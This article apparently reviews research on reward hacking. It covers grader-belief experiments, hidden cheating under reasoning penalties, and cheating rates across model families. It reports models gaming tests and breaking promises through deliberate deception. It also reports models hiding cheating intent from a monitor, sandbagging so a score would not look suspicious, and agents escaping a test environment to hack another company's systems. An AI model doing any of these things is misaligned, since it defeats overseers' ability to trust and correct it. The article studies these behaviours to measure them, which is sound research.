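Explicit instructions reduced gaming much more in some settings than in others. Telling models not to record invalid sales cut gaming in the sales setting almost to zero, so models may have gamed that task at least partly because they weren't sure what the user would accept. Telling them not to write special cases for the tests reduced gaming of the programming problems by much less, a result that misunderstanding can't easily explain.

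MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The rate of reward hacking was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase might be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't help.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model is following its grader, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained a model to predict their text. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The measure is

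grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers double quotes

If the first copy uses single quotes in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents need two authorities who disagree. In early trials with only one authority, a model that learned the grader liked a certain style could infer that users liked it too, and adopt it to please them. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models may recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the user's preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

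Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies of a model at different stages of training, from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader gap grew during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at remembering the documents, since better memory should have affected those gaps too. However, the growth was clear in only two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed in the other two.

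They then tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. This table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
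|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader over the leadership. In one transcript, it wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, described its own plan as "explicit deception", and broke the promise anyway. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, but each rate comes from about 300 attempts. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

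This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a reward-seeker. The late checkpoint's behaviour followed a new belief it had picked up from reading, so it was doing more than repeating habits that had once earned reward. The result doesn't show how the released version of o3 behaves, since OpenAI trained that version further. The documents also described situations much like the test, and they seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint to well below its original rate.

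Some checks also support the method. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, although the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

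The documents' descriptions of the grader had almost no effect on Kimi K2.5, yet Ozer and colleagues found that the ordinary version cheated in 78 percent of attempts. That looks more like Turner's account, in which a model keeps doing what training reinforced. But the 2-point gap covers only one feature of coding style, and a Chinese model may not treat an OpenAI grader as its own.

### Penalties and hidden cheating

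If a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, developers can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. Penalising reasoning that mentions a shortcut can teach the model to hide its intent rather than stop cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

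A penalty for mentioning shortcuts can train a model to take them without mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward by 0.5. A shortcut that the model mentions then earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1. The update will favour the unmentioned shortcut whether or not the model intends to hide anything.

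Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training had gone well. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if performance suffers. Hochberg uses a mathematical model to show more generally that imperfect penalties can replace open cheating with concealed cheating.

### Newer models that cheat less

In the summer of 2026, AI models were still cheating on tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

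Some models released since then cheat much less. Ozer and colleagues ran their faulty-test experiment on six families of models. The table compares two recent versions from each, and its last column shows how often the later version's final report mentioned the conflict between the test and the specification:

| Family | Earlier version | Later version | Conflict reported by later version |
|---|---|---|---|
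| Claude | Sonnet 5: 80% cheated | Opus 5: 2% | 100% |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol: 97% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0% | 87% |
| Gemini | 3.8 Flash: 67% | 4 Argon: 13% | 57% |
| Qwen | 3.7 Plus: 68% | 3.8 Max: 17% | 97% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813: 60% | V4.1 Flash: 43% | 85% |
| Kimi | K3: 95% | K3.1 Pro: 90% | 17% |

The three Claude versions after Opus 5 never cheated in 60 attempts each. With so few attempts, the true rate for each version could be as high as about 5 percent, but that is still far below 80 percent. Better programming skill can't explain the drop, because the earlier versions could already write the correct functions.

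The decline was also sudden. Versions released from early 2025 to mid-2026 cheated often, with an average for each half-year of between 73 and 77 percent of attempts. For versions released from July 2026 onwards, the average was 45 percent. Ozer and colleagues chose July as the dividing line after seeing the data, so the exact date is not very reliable. They also note that their study can't show what caused the decline.

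Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a separate test with similar results, in which the AI security company Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios five times each. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

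With 25 scenarios and five runs of each, 0.8 percent is one run out of 125. The difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent could easily be luck, but both figures are too far from 62.8 percent for luck to explain the gap.

### Better aims or a better fit to the test?

A model could cheat less because its goals are closer to what the user wants, or because it has learned that graders now penalise code that special-cases the tests and reward reports of broken tests. Either would produce the low rates in the table.

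Models may have learned to handle this kind of test. Researchers have published tasks with deliberately faulty tests since 2025, so developers have had time to train on similar ones, though Ozer and colleagues don't know whether they did. Cheating rates also vary a lot between tests, so a zero on one doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models long tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none of the shortcuts, yet it cheated in 77 percent of the attempts in the faulty-test experiment.

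On the other hand, Claude Opus 5.5 did well both on Gray Swan's scenarios and on small programming tasks with a faulty test. These are quite different, so the improvement seems to extend beyond one kind of test. It is also valuable whatever its cause, because GPT-6.1 Sol usually reports a broken test to the user, whereas GPT-5.5 cheated every time and almost never mentioned the problem.

The reason for the improvement matters more when nobody can check the work. Suppose a model writes honest code because it expects a grader to look for special cases. That reason doesn't apply to a research summary whose sources nobody will read. A model whose goal is to give the user what they asked for has the same reason to be honest in both cases.

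Evidence from inside models gives some cause for concern. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. They also describe how Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Screening only for implausibly good results would not have caught this.

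Changing a model's beliefs about its grader could help settle the question. If Claude Opus 5.5 still reported broken tests after learning that graders reward saying nothing about them, that would be much better evidence of good aims than another low cheating rate. Højmark and colleagues have tested this method on o3 checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which are all older than the models whose cheating rates fell.

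### Retraining models that have learned to cheat

The same uncertainty arises when developers try to correct a model that has learned to cheat. In an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, further training with human feedback made such a model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming. Developers who tested it only in chat could have concluded that they had fixed it. MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still working on the problem in October 2026.

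Anthropic's earlier study also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The aim was to limit what else the model learns from hacking, not to stop it from hacking in training. Training reinforces breaking the rules when it rewards hacking that the prompt forbids. If the prompt allows hacking, the model can earn the same reward without disobeying. Anthropic found that strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage work and lie.

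This fits Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine what a system learns. The rewarded actions can be identical with and without a sentence in the prompt permitting the hack, but that sentence changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues caution that giving permission is only a partial remedy and can still have unwanted effects on the model's later behaviour. It also doesn't fix the grader, which still rewards the hack.
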